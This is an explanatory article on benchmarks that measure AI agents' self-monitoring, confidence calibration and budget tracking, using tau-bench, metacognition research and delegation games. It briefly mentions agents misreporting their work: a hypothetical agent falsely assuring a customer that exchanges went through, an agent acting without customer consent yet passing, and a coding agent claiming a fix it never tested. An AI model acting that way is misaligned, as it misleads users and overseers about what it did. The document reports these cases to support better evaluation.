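# Benchmarks for self-monitoring and stability in AI systems, and how they differ from task-completion benchmarks

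## What task-completion scores leave out

A benchmark for an AI system is a fixed set of test problems and a rule for scoring what the system does with them. Most benchmarks for systems that carry out tasks are task-completion benchmarks, which score only whether the required end result exists when the system stops. That result is software that passes a set of checks in a coding test, or the right entry in a database in a customer-service test.

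A smaller group of benchmarks measures the system's condition while it works. Some test self-monitoring, which means forming and using information about one's own condition, such as confidence, memory contents, and remaining budget. Others test stability, which means whether the system keeps working or recovers after a disturbance, and whether it behaves the same way when nothing relevant has changed. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychology for self-monitoring and from safety engineering for stability.

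Most of the systems tested are agents, which consist of a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text; it cannot look up an order or cancel a flight by itself. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of steps, so that the model's output can trigger an action and the result can come back as new input. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same definition. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the score even if the model stays the same.

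### One task, from request to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent handles customer support and must follow a written policy. It has seven tools that change the shop's database and eight that do not, such as those for looking up an order or passing the customer to a human. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. Each of the 115 retail tasks allows at most 30 agent actions, counting both tool calls and messages to the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) extended the design to telephone support, where the customer has tools too, and *J-tau* (2026) adapts it to Japanese.

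Each script is supposed to leave only one correct outcome, which makes the scoring mechanical. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced and sets a value, r_action, to 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Some customers also need to hear particular facts. In one task a woman wants to know how much money she would save in each of two ways, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. A second value, r_output, is 1 if all such facts appear. The score for the run is the product:

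r = r_action × r_output

Half a solution therefore earns nothing.

Yao and colleagues print one failed run in full. The customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from an order he has received: a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat that works with Apple HomeKit for one that works with Google Home. The shop's policy permits one exchange per order and requires the agent to collect all the items to be exchanged first. The agent should therefore make a single call to the exchange tool that lists both items.

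Rossi first mentions "a couple of exchanges". He prefers not to give his email address in a chat, so the agent finds his account by name and zip code and asks for the details of the exchanges. He starts with the keyboard. The agent looks up the order, which is marked "delivered", and then looks up the keyboards. The version he wants is out of stock, so he settles for one without a backlight at $269.16. The agent lists the details, and he confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool, which returns the updated order with a refund of $3.17 and a new status, "exchange requested".

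Then Rossi brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one at $249.01, gets a second confirmation and calls the exchange tool again, but gets an error because the tool accepts only orders whose status is "delivered". The agent mentions the error in a note, insists there that the order's status is "indeed 'delivered'", and transfers Rossi to a human, which ends the run. The database holds an exchange for the keyboard and none for the thermostat, so r_action is 0 and the agent fails the task.

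The zero is correct, but it is the only result in the table, and it omits much that the shop would want to know, such as whether the agent had any signal that things were going wrong. This agent did at least stop and call for a human. An agent that falsely assured Rossi that both exchanges had gone through would also have scored 0, and he would not have learned of the failure until the thermostat didn't arrive.

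A single run also doesn't show whether the next attempt would turn out the same way. Consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts under the same conditions turn out alike, and outcome consistency considers only whether each attempt succeeds or fails. Two agents can both average 50% even if one solves the same half of the tasks every time and the other has an even chance on every task. A shop could use the first agent by having staff handle the requests it fails, but it would not know which requests to keep from the second.

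Or suppose the shop's programmers rename the database field "status" to "order_state". The job is the same, and a human clerk would hardly notice, but running the original task a thousand times would not show whether the agent can handle the new name. Testers can find out by applying a perturbation, which is a controlled change that leaves the task the same. They can change the wording of a request, the tools, the surroundings or the agent's own memory.

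The score also doesn't reflect how much harm a failure causes. Rossi loses some time while a person sorts out his thermostat. If the agent had cancelled a pending order that the customer wanted to keep, the score would still be 0. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures each of these four gaps separately.

A passing score can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent and still leave the database in the correct state.

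### The state of the task and the state of the system

The full record of an agent's steps in one attempt at a task is its trajectory. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write it as a sequence:

(o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

Each *a* is an action, and each *o* is something the agent receives, such as a tool's reply or a message from the customer. The Rossi run has 14 actions by tau-bench's count. The score depends almost entirely on the state of the database after the last action.

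The state of the task and the state of the system both change along a trajectory. The state of the task is how far the job has got, such as what the order record contains or which flight is reserved. The state of the system is the condition of the agent. An internal state here is any variable inside the model or its scaffold, such as a pattern of activity in the network, a confidence signal, a stored memory or a remaining budget. In the Rossi run, the trajectory shows part of both the task state and the system state.

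| Point in the run | State of the task: the order record | State of the system: order status in the agent's context | State of the system: actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the order lookup (action 4) | "delivered" | "delivered" | 26 |
| After the keyboard exchange (action 8) | "exchange requested", keyboard only | "delivered" from the lookup, "exchange requested" from the exchange tool | 22 |
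| At the hand-off (action 14) | "exchange requested", keyboard only | both entries still there; the note uses "delivered" | 16 |

The context here is the running text that the scaffold feeds to the model at every step. By the hand-off, the new status had been in the context for six actions and the agent had budget left, but it still wrote the old status in its note.

Reading an order's status correctly shows only that an agent is good at reading order records. Self-monitoring concerns the agent's own state, which here included its reliance on an outdated copy of the order. To monitor itself, the agent would have had to detect the conflict between the two entries and act on it, for instance by looking up the order again before blaming the system. A benchmark builder who doesn't separate these abilities will end up with a second test of task skill.

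Confidence is missing from the table because nothing in the run recorded it. A tester can usually check the state of the task directly. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with a message saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of the message. There is no comparable database for the agent's confidence at action 12. A tester can ask the agent, but the answer is another message that needs checking, just as the booking announcement does.

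### Monitoring and control

Detecting one's own state and acting on it are separate abilities. Later work has mostly adopted the version of this distinction that Nelson and Narens (1990) gave in *Metamemory*. They split thinking into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of that work. They defined monitoring as the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, which updates the model, and control as the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops something at the object-level. Control by itself brings back no information, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring.

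Their running example is a student studying for an exam. Learning the items is object-level work. Monitoring is judging, as she studies, how well each item has stuck. She compares that judgment with the mastery she thinks the exam will demand. Control is her decision to give the item more time or try another method if it falls short, or to move on if it doesn't.

A failed task alone doesn't show whether an agent's monitoring or its control was at fault. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment, from Nelson's earlier work with Leonesio, in which college students studied at their own pace and were told to stay on each item until they were sure they would recall it. They recalled 49% of the items on the test that followed. They may have felt sure too early, which would be a fault in monitoring, or moved on before they felt sure, which would be a fault in control. The recall score alone can't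 distinguish between these explanations.

Monitoring and control can also occur without each other. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the framework to AI testing and identifies both cases. A student who senses that they are not learning the vocabulary but closes the book anyway is monitoring without control, while one who spends exactly two minutes on every word, easy or hard, shows control without monitoring. The Rossi agent's hand-off to a human was an act of control, but it is weak evidence of monitoring, since an agent that hands over after every error message would have done the same. Testing for monitoring requires comparing many runs to see whether the agent hands over more often when it is actually failing.

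### Where the ideas come from

The study of this ability in people goes back to the developmental psychologist John Flavell, who introduced the term metamemory in 1971 for the monitoring and control of one's own learning and remembering. Metacognition is a broader term that covers what people know about thinking, including their own, and how they use that knowledge to regulate what they do. Flavell separated metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences, and Upreti and colleagues use the same distinction in their account of agents. Knowing that long lists are hard to memorise is metacognitive knowledge, while sensing halfway through a list that you aren't retaining it is a metacognitive experience. In a benchmark, asking a system which subjects it is good at comes closer to testing the knowledge, and asking whether the answer it just gave is right comes closer to testing the experience.

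Animals cannot say whether they remember something, so researchers had to infer it from behaviour. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed monkeys an image and, after a delay, let them take a memory test for a good reward or decline it for a smaller, certain one. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, an Emory University thesis, predicts that an animal that can monitor its memory should score better when it is free to decline than when the test is compulsory, because it will skip the trials on which its memory is weak. The experimenters also varied the delay, since memories fade and a monkey that monitors its memory should decline more often after a long wait. Hampton's monkeys did decline when they were unlikely to pick the right image. However, after long training on one type of test, an animal might simply learn which trials are difficult and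 avoid those, with no access to its memory. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, addressed this objection by checking whether the behaviour carried over to other kinds of test, and reported that it did. The same objection applies to a language model that declines hard questions, since it too may be reacting to what hard questions usually look like.

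These experiments test for a signal that varies with the strength of a memory and guides a choice. They leave open whether any experience accompanies the signal. Times Higher Education quoted Marc Hauser, then a specialist in animal intelligence at Harvard, who welcomed Hampton's result as an important advance but added a caution about its experiential side. Benchmarks for AI systems have the same limit. A good result is evidence that a system has usable information about its own state and acts on it, but does not establish that the system is conscious.

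A tester also doesn't have to settle that question before using a system's reports about itself. Nelson and Narens compared introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers looked through theirs and assumed the view was accurate, whereas someone who studies optics examines the telescope itself to learn what it shows correctly and where it distorts. Nelson and Narens took the second approach to people's reports about their own minds, treating them as data to be explained.

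## Deciding what to measure and what to check it against

Before writing any test items, the builder of a self-monitoring benchmark has five decisions to make, in this order:

1. Write down the claim that the score should support.
2. Name the internal state that the claim is about.
3. Find a reference record, which is independent evidence of what that state was.
4. Name the rival explanation that could produce the same score, and find a way to exclude it.
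5. State what somebody will do with the result.

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to know whether the agent can tell when it has failed a customer. A useful claim would be that the agent states lower confidence in runs it has failed than in runs it has completed, because a list of runs could show this to be false. The claim that the agent is self-aware is useless because no result would contradict it. The state to measure is then the agent's confidence that it has met the request, and the record to check it against is the database comparison that tau-bench already makes. As with Hampton's monkeys, the obvious rival explanation is that the agent only recognises requests that look difficult. Comparing failed and successful runs of the same request would rule this out.

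How the owner plans to use the agent's confidence estimates affects how to score them. If she wants staff to check the least confident tenth of runs, the agent only has to rank its runs correctly. If she wants to quote customers a probability, that probability has to be accurate.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) worked out the trade-off in one such use. Agents were asked partway through a job whether it could still succeed. Stopping a job once the agent declared it impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed jobs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models produce text and companies bill for it.) A buyer can use these figures to decide whether to adopt the rule, which is hard to do with a "budget awareness" score alone.

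### Which record fits which state

The choice of record depends on the state, and so does the rival explanation.

| Internal state | What the tester scores | Reference record | A rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its own answer is correct | Stated confidence | The answer key | The question would look hard to anyone |
| Its own later behaviour | A prediction of what it will do | The later run | Most models would do the same thing there |
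| An activation, meaning the activity in some part of the network | A report that the activity has changed | A direct reading of the network | The text in the context gives the answer away |
| Its remaining budget | An estimate of what is left | The system log | The scaffold displays a counter |
| A regulated variable, such as a simulated robot's battery charge | Actions that keep it within limits | The simulator's value | A fixed routine, such as recharging every 50 steps, would do as well |

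Some of these records reflect the state more directly than others. An answer key shows whether the answer was right, but not what signal, if any, lies behind the agent's confidence. Reading the network's activity is much more direct, but it requires access that companies selling models usually withhold, and researchers still have to establish what the activity means. A token budget is a good state to start with because its log is exact and easy to collect.

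### Why sensitivity is not monitoring

A thermometer's reading changes with the temperature, but the thermometer cannot detect that its reading is wrong and correct it. Wu and Xiao (2026) use this example in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* to distinguish sensitivity from monitoring, and they leave open whether any system has experiences. Agents can be sensitive in the same way. An agent's answers might get worse as its context fills up, and a tester could then estimate from them how full the context is, even if nothing in the agent uses that information.

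A thermostat closes a loop by comparing the temperature with a setting and switching the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. Wu and Xiao accept that a thermostat isn't a self-monitor, because a person chose the setting. The temperature is also a state of the room, not of the thermostat. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) distinguishes a thermostat regulating a room from an organism regulating its own body temperature. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, also object that a thermostat can't adapt its response or combine the temperature with other information.

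*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a self-driving car as a machine example of monitoring without control. The car has a subsystem that reports errors but can't change how the car drives.

Wu and Xiao's own experiment is useful because it adds a further test for each stronger claim. They trained pairs of small neural networks from scratch on a game. Each network received a private number only at the start and had to act on both its own number and its partner's, so the two had to exchange messages. Each message carried a small penalty. Each network also received an echo of its own last message, which Wu and Xiao sometimes replaced with a random token. A network that monitors its messages should send another one after a wrong echo. When Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch, the sender's chance of sending a message at the next step rose by 23 percentage points on average over ten trained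 pairs.

That result could still be a reaction to anything odd on the input line. To claim that the response was specific to the network's own message, Wu and Xiao needed a yoked control, in which the line carries a signal with the same statistics from a different run. They trained ten more pairs with "echoes" taken from other games. These pairs learned to play about as well, but their response to a mismatch was practically zero.

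A network might also rely on the designers having marked one input as its own, so in another version both players' messages arrived in random order without labels. Changing the network's own message raised its chance of speaking by 24 points, compared with 7 points for changing its partner's message. The networks had therefore learned to tell the two apart, though imperfectly.

Showing that the network, unlike a thermostat, had its own standard of comparison required examining its internal activity. A simple classifier could recover the intended message from that activity every time, but the message actually sent only about 75% of the time, so the network had retained the intended message.

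Finally, the sender could be responding to any mismatch automatically, whether or not a correction would help. On an otherwise clean channel, Wu and Xiao moved the mismatch from the first step of the game to the second and then the third, when the partner had less use for a correction. The follow-up message's benefit to the partner's accuracy fell from 25 points to 8 and then 1, and the sender's response fell from 36 points to 16 and then 3.

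These networks had a vocabulary of seven tokens, so their results can't be used to predict anything about large language models. But a tester can make the same comparisons with a language model by feeding it a signal from a different run, removing the labels from its inputs, or changing how much a correction is worth.

### A common profile or a test for each purpose

Upreti and colleagues propose measuring every agent on the same five criteria. Four correspond to parts that most agents have. The fifth, metacognitive monitoring, belongs to a supervising layer that Upreti and colleagues think current designs usually lack.

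| Criterion | Part of the agent | What a tester could measure | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Control flow, which determines the next step | Stable answers after irrelevant edits, different answers after relevant ones | The framing or history of the request |
| Temporal continuity | Memory | Recall over time, kept commitments, noticing contradictions | Adds contradictory facts or extends the session beyond the context window |
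| Multimodal coordination | Tools | Improvement over the best single source, noticing conflicts between sources | Removes tools or types of input |
| Adaptive interaction | Planning | Switching strategy after a failure | Puts different kinds of error into tool results |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Usually missing | Confidence at different difficulties, predictions of its own results, noticing failure unprompted | Varies the difficulty, sets unsolvable tasks, asks for predictions |

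Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, averaged over a set of tasks. Upreti and colleagues keep the five scores separate because averaging them would hide the differences they are looking for. They hypothesize that agents with the same task score will differ on these five scores, and that the differences will predict which failures each agent has in real use.

Nobody has run that test. Upreti and colleagues leave the empirical benchmark to future work and call their sample profiles illustrative. They also haven't yet chosen the thresholds or the rules for combining scores. A proper trial would need matched agents, unseen sets of changes and repeated runs.

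The worked example from Upreti and colleagues also shows that it can be hard to assign a failure to one criterion. A coding agent corrects a faulty comparison, undoes the correction in a later edit, and then claims to have fixed the failing test, which it has not rerun. They attribute the false claim to control flow and planning, but it would fit just as well under metacognitive monitoring, since one of their measures for that is noticing failure unprompted. They accept that one mistake can lower several scores, but a benchmark builder would need a rule for such cases so that different people score the same run the same way.

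Meertens and colleagues argue that an evaluation should suit the system's domain, cover several dimensions separately, work for a single machine or a group, and predict task performance while still identifying general abilities. The tester picks the abilities that matter for the system's job, since a warehouse robot and a program that classifies medical images need different ones. A system can also have more awareness than its job requires.

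Their evidence is an experiment by Lee and others with a swarm of robots that moved goods in a warehouse. The experiment varied whether the robots knew a box's exact location or only which quarter of the floor it was in, and whether they could diagnose their own faults or only detect them. The robots were not most efficient when they had the most detailed information of both kinds. This is one scenario with one measure of success, but it refutes the assumption that a higher awareness score always means a better system.

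The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Upreti and colleagues agree that a low profile is often fine, for example in a program that summarises a text in a single step and has little use for memory or planning. They would measure all five criteria and then decide which scores matter, whereas Meertens and colleagues would decide before testing. A company choosing an agent for one job has good reason to decide first, because it avoids paying for irrelevant tests. Somebody comparing agents built for different jobs needs at least some common measures. Meertens and colleagues leave the tasks and metrics to whoever builds the test, so their proposal is no closer to a finished benchmark than that of Upreti and colleagues.

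Google DeepMind's framework is broader than either. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including metacognition, which covers both monitoring and control. They want tests that target one faculty at a time, use unpublished questions, vary in format and are independently checked. People take the same tests, and each system's result is placed within the range of human results.

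Burnell and colleagues list metacognition among the areas where good benchmarks are scarce. Google announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) and invited outsiders to fill the gap through a competition with $200,000 in prizes. Metacognition was one of the competition's five tracks.

The human comparison makes sense for confidence in an answer, which people can also state, but less so for a token budget, which people don't have. The framework's advice on tools is more useful for budgets. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they warn that a tool can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its searching. A displayed token counter has the same effect on a test of budget tracking.

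### Does a coding agent track its token budget?

Suppose a company gives its coding agent 40,000 tokens for each job and wants to know whether the agent keeps track of them. The claim to test is that, with no counter on display, the agent can estimate how many tokens it has left (monitoring) and changes its plans when too few remain (control). The state being monitored is the number of tokens left, which is 40,000 minus all the tokens the agent has used.

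The record to check against is the scaffold's log, and the agent has to know what the log counts. A prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives a workable rule, which counts the agent's reasoning and code towards the budget but not the task description or the environment's replies. The tester should also note whether the scaffold deletes old reasoning from the context, because the agent would then have used tokens it can no longer see.

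A good estimate could have several rival explanations. The agent might be reading a counter, like the one in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), which shows the agent before each step how much of each tool's budget it has used and how much remains. It might count steps and assume that each uses about the same amount of the budget. Lin and colleagues compared agents' predictions with this kind of straight-line projection in a simulated warehouse business. The agents usually predicted storage use better than the projection did, but the projection was often about as good at predicting money spent. An agent might also go by the length of the text in its context, much of which it didn't write.

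BAGEN, the closest existing test, measures how well an agent can forecast the tokens it still needs to finish a job. Lin and colleagues first let an agent finish a job without a limit. They then replayed the run up to each step, gave the agent a summary of what it had used so far, and asked for a range for the tokens still needed. A range that misses the true figure scores 0, and one that contains it scores higher the narrower it is. If the job needs 10,000 more tokens, "8,000 to 12,000" scores 0.6. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software, Claude Opus 4.7's ranges contained the true figure 30.3% of the time in jobs that it went on to complete. Because the agent is given its running total, BAGEN doesn't test whether it can track its own usage, and an agent that knew exactly how much it had used could still forecast badly.

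To test tracking, the scaffold hides the counter and the tester varies how many tokens the agent uses without changing the number of steps or the length of the context. Suppose the agent has used 16,000 tokens when it has to edit a long file. In the *write* version, the editing tool accepts only complete files, so the agent must write all 8,000 tokens. In the *read* version, the tool accepts just the changed lines and prints the complete file back. The context ends up nearly the same in both versions, but the agent has about 16,000 tokens left in the write version and about 24,000 in the read version.

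The tester now asks how many tokens are left. It's best to ask a copy of the run, since answering costs tokens. Lin and colleagues asked for estimates on replayed runs for the same reason. The tracking score is the difference between the agent's estimates divided by the difference in the log:

D = (estimate in read − estimate in write) / (log in read − log in write)

Suppose one agent answers 22,000 in the read version and 15,000 in the write version. Its D is 7,000 / 8,000, or about 0.88. Another agent answers 18,000 both times, so its D is 0. The second agent would have looked accurate in the write version alone, where it was off by only 2,000 tokens. An agent that counts steps or goes by the length of the context would also score about 0. The tester should report the average error next to D, because an agent that always guesses 10,000 too high would still get a perfect D of 1.

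To test the control part of the claim, the tester gives the agent a choice that depends on the budget. In both versions, the agent has a tool for handing over partial work with a list of what is missing. The tester also tells it that the rest of the job takes about 20,000 tokens, so that a bad forecast doesn't affect the result. The agent can finish in the read version but not in the write version. The action score is the share of write runs in which the agent hands over early minus the same share for read runs. If those shares are 60% and 15%, the score is 0.45. An agent that always hands over early would score 0.

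The comparison condition repeats both versions with the counter displayed after every step. D should then be close to 1, and if it isn't, the agent has probably misunderstood the question or the counting rule. An agent that acts well with the counter and badly without it was missing the number. If it acts badly even with the counter, it had the number and didn't use it. A high D without the counter combined with a low action score would mean that the agent can monitor itself but doesn't use what it tracks to control its actions.

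Anyone with the transcript could count the words, so a high D still wouldn't show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own state that an outsider couldn't get as well or as easily.

The company can use the result to decide whether its scaffold needs a counter. If the agent acts just as well without one, the counter is unnecessary. If it acts worse, displaying a counter is an easy fix, and the score with the counter displayed is the one that matters to the company.

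## Testing whether a system knows when it is right and acts on it

The tester asks the system a set of questions, marks its answers against an answer key, and records its confidence in each one. Comparing the confidence with the marks tests monitoring, or whether the system knows when it is right. The tester then tests control, or whether the system acts on that knowledge, by offering it a choice such as answering a question or passing it to someone else. The rewards are set so that the better option depends on how likely the system is to be right.

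The rewards determine when a model should skip a question. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) describes one test in which a model gains 3 points for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gains 1 for skipping. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns 3p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than the guaranteed point only if p is above 0.5. A model with a better than even chance on every question should therefore never skip, and the tester would learn nothing about its self-monitoring by counting its skips. The test needs some questions where the model's chance is above 0.5 and some where it is below.

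It also helps to compare the system with two fixed policies, answering everything and declining everything. If the system doesn't score higher than both, using its confidence to decide when to answer has no benefit over following a fixed policy.

### Asking, reading probabilities, or offering a way out

The simplest way to get a model's confidence rating is to ask for a number. This works with any model, but the number may only reflect how hard questions of that kind usually look. In work by Dai that Cacioli cites, replacing the usual 0–100 scale with a 0–20 one substantially changed how well models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, because models tend to pick round numbers.

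A tester can also measure confidence from token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including A, B, C and D in a multiple-choice test. The highest of those four probabilities is one measure of confidence. Another is entropy, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the options are about equal. Some companies don't return these probabilities, and entropy is hard to define for longer answers because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Models that reason before answering have usually settled on an option by the time they output a letter, so their entropy varies little.

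Token probabilities also don't show that the model can use the information they contain. Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that a model has no direct access to these probabilities while choosing its next token, although it may have access to an earlier signal that correlates with them.

Letting a system decline or delegate tasks comes closest to testing whether it uses its confidence. Hampton similarly let monkeys decline a memory test. But a system's result also depends on how willing it is to decline at all.

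Ackerman compared the three methods on the same questions. Stated confidence followed outward signs of difficulty, such as the topic, more closely than decisions to delegate did. In most cases, it followed the token probabilities less closely than those decisions did. In a simpler game, models could skip a question but not hand it to a teammate. The results were broadly similar to those for delegation, but skipping depended somewhat more on how hard the question would look to anyone.

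### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. When a calibrated model states a confidence of 0.7, it is right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can have either without the other. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction for agents' confidence in whole tasks.

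Suppose two models each get 6 of 10 questions right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.6 every time. Model B gives 0.9 for each right answer and 0.7 for each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.34 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.202 |

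To find the expected calibration error, or ECE, the tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by its share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. B has six answers at 0.9 confidence, all right, and four at 0.7, all wrong. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34.

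AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. B's right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. Every comparison for A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random confidences would give on average.

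The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A's Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24, and B's is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.202. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so someone who saw only these two numbers would think the models were much alike.

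The difference between A and B matters when a model can skip questions. Under Wang's skipping rule, both models would answer everything, because neither ever gives a confidence below 0.5, and each would earn 6 × 3 − 4 = 14 points. But suppose an earlier set of questions showed that B is wrong whenever it gives 0.7. Raising B's cut-off to 0.8 would make it skip the four questions it would get wrong and earn 22 points. No cut-off can do this for A, which gives the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. Testers can often correct poor calibration afterwards in this way, but they can't fix confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

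### How task accuracy affects these scores

A benchmark for self-monitoring shouldn't score a model higher merely for answering more questions correctly, but most common measures do so to some extent.

| Measure | Effect of task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score | Direct. A model that always gives its true success rate scores 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. |
| ECE | Direct if confidence stays the same. A model that always gives 0.9 has an ECE of 0.3 at 60% accuracy and 0 at 90%. |
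| AUROC | Indirect. The number of right answers doesn't enter the formula, but AUROC tends to rise with skill. |
| Meta-d′ | Tends to rise with skill. |
| Meta-d′ divided by d′ | Meant to remove the effect of skill. |

AUROC tends to rise with skill because a skilled respondent's errors are mostly on questions where the evidence was weak and confidence was low. A less skilled respondent also has weak evidence for many right answers, so its confidence levels for right and wrong answers overlap more.

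Meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012 for experiments with people, puts confidence and task skill on the same scale. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, such as true and false statements. It is the distance between the average evidence for each kind, in units of the evidence's random variation. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings in an ideal respondent, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each answer. If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal respondent with a d′ of 1. Its M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.5.

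The M-ratio is the fairest of these measures for comparing models of different skill, but it relies on assumptions about how the evidence varies. It also needs questions with definite right answers and, like AUROC, enough errors from each model. In a separate study, Cacioli applied it to the token probabilities of four small open-weight models over 224,000 trials, and the models' ranking by M-ratio was the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that ranking models by accuracy can't substitute for ranking them by self-monitoring.

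### Delegating to a teammate

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate try to answer as many questions correctly as possible as a team. Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken. The questions came from GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, which has short factual questions. Ackerman also converted each set into the other's format to separate the effect of subject from the effect of format.

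Each model first answers all the questions alone. In the game, the prompt begins with 50 other questions and shows which ones the teammate got right. The model then either answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate. A model that can sense its own confidence and acts on it should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

The model might also delegate the questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured how closely its decisions to answer or delegate followed its baseline results, after controlling for the topic, the length of the question and human ratings of its difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the model answered every question it had got right at baseline and delegated the rest. The highest correlation for any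 model on any question set was 0.3.

This is a strict measure, because a model can be confidently wrong. In the baseline test, the models' token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75, so a model that used them perfectly would still have made many mistakes. Ackerman repeated the analysis using the entropy of the baseline answer instead of its correctness, which tests whether a model uses whatever signal it has. On this version, the best model scored nearly 0.5, and newer models tended to do better than older ones.

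The practical benefit was small. A team that uses confidence well should get more questions right than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most of the other teams did substantially worse than their better member. Several models also delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they had done better than average on such questions.

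The effect could also arise without any monitoring. In the main game, the model writes either its answer or the letter for delegation, so a strong candidate answer could make the model less likely to write the delegation letter. Ackerman ran another version in which the model first outputs only its decision and sees the question again if it has chosen to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

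### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would say, which is different from knowing that it knows something. He shows the model a question from the baseline test, tells it, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different answer. The model can't see its earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would normally say and avoid that.

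Models also change their answers when only the wording changes. To control for this, Ackerman told them instead that their response had been lost in transmission and asked them to choose again. The score is the increase in changed answers from the control to the game, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, it scores 40 / 80 = 0.5. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have.

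A model could do fairly well here without anticipating anything, and Ackerman checked three ways of doing so:

- It could pick at random. But on questions that they had got wrong at baseline, the models with raised change rates were right more often than chance would allow.
- It could pick an option that it finds implausible. In that case it shouldn't favour its original second choice. An interim report on the same games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, gives the figures for GPT-4.1. When that model changed its answer, it took its second choice 57% of the time on GPQA and 71% on the factual questions, compared with 33% by chance.
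- It could add noise to its choice, which would raise its entropy. Grok 3 and several others did have higher entropy in the game, so this explanation remains open for them.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both question sets. Even so, models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at baseline. If they were avoiding answers by first predicting them, the answers they were surest of should have been the easiest to avoid. Ackerman concludes that the models at the least simulate themselves differently from how people do.

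Success at this game also didn't go together with success at delegation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best team results, while OpenAI's models showed the clearest evidence of self-prediction. A benchmark that reports a single "self-knowledge" score would hide this difference.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's battery offers the choice after the answer. It has 524 items in six tasks, which cover learning, confidence, social reasoning, attention, executive function and planning ahead. In the first five tasks, the model answers and then decides whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet that it is right. The main score is the withdraw delta:

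withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

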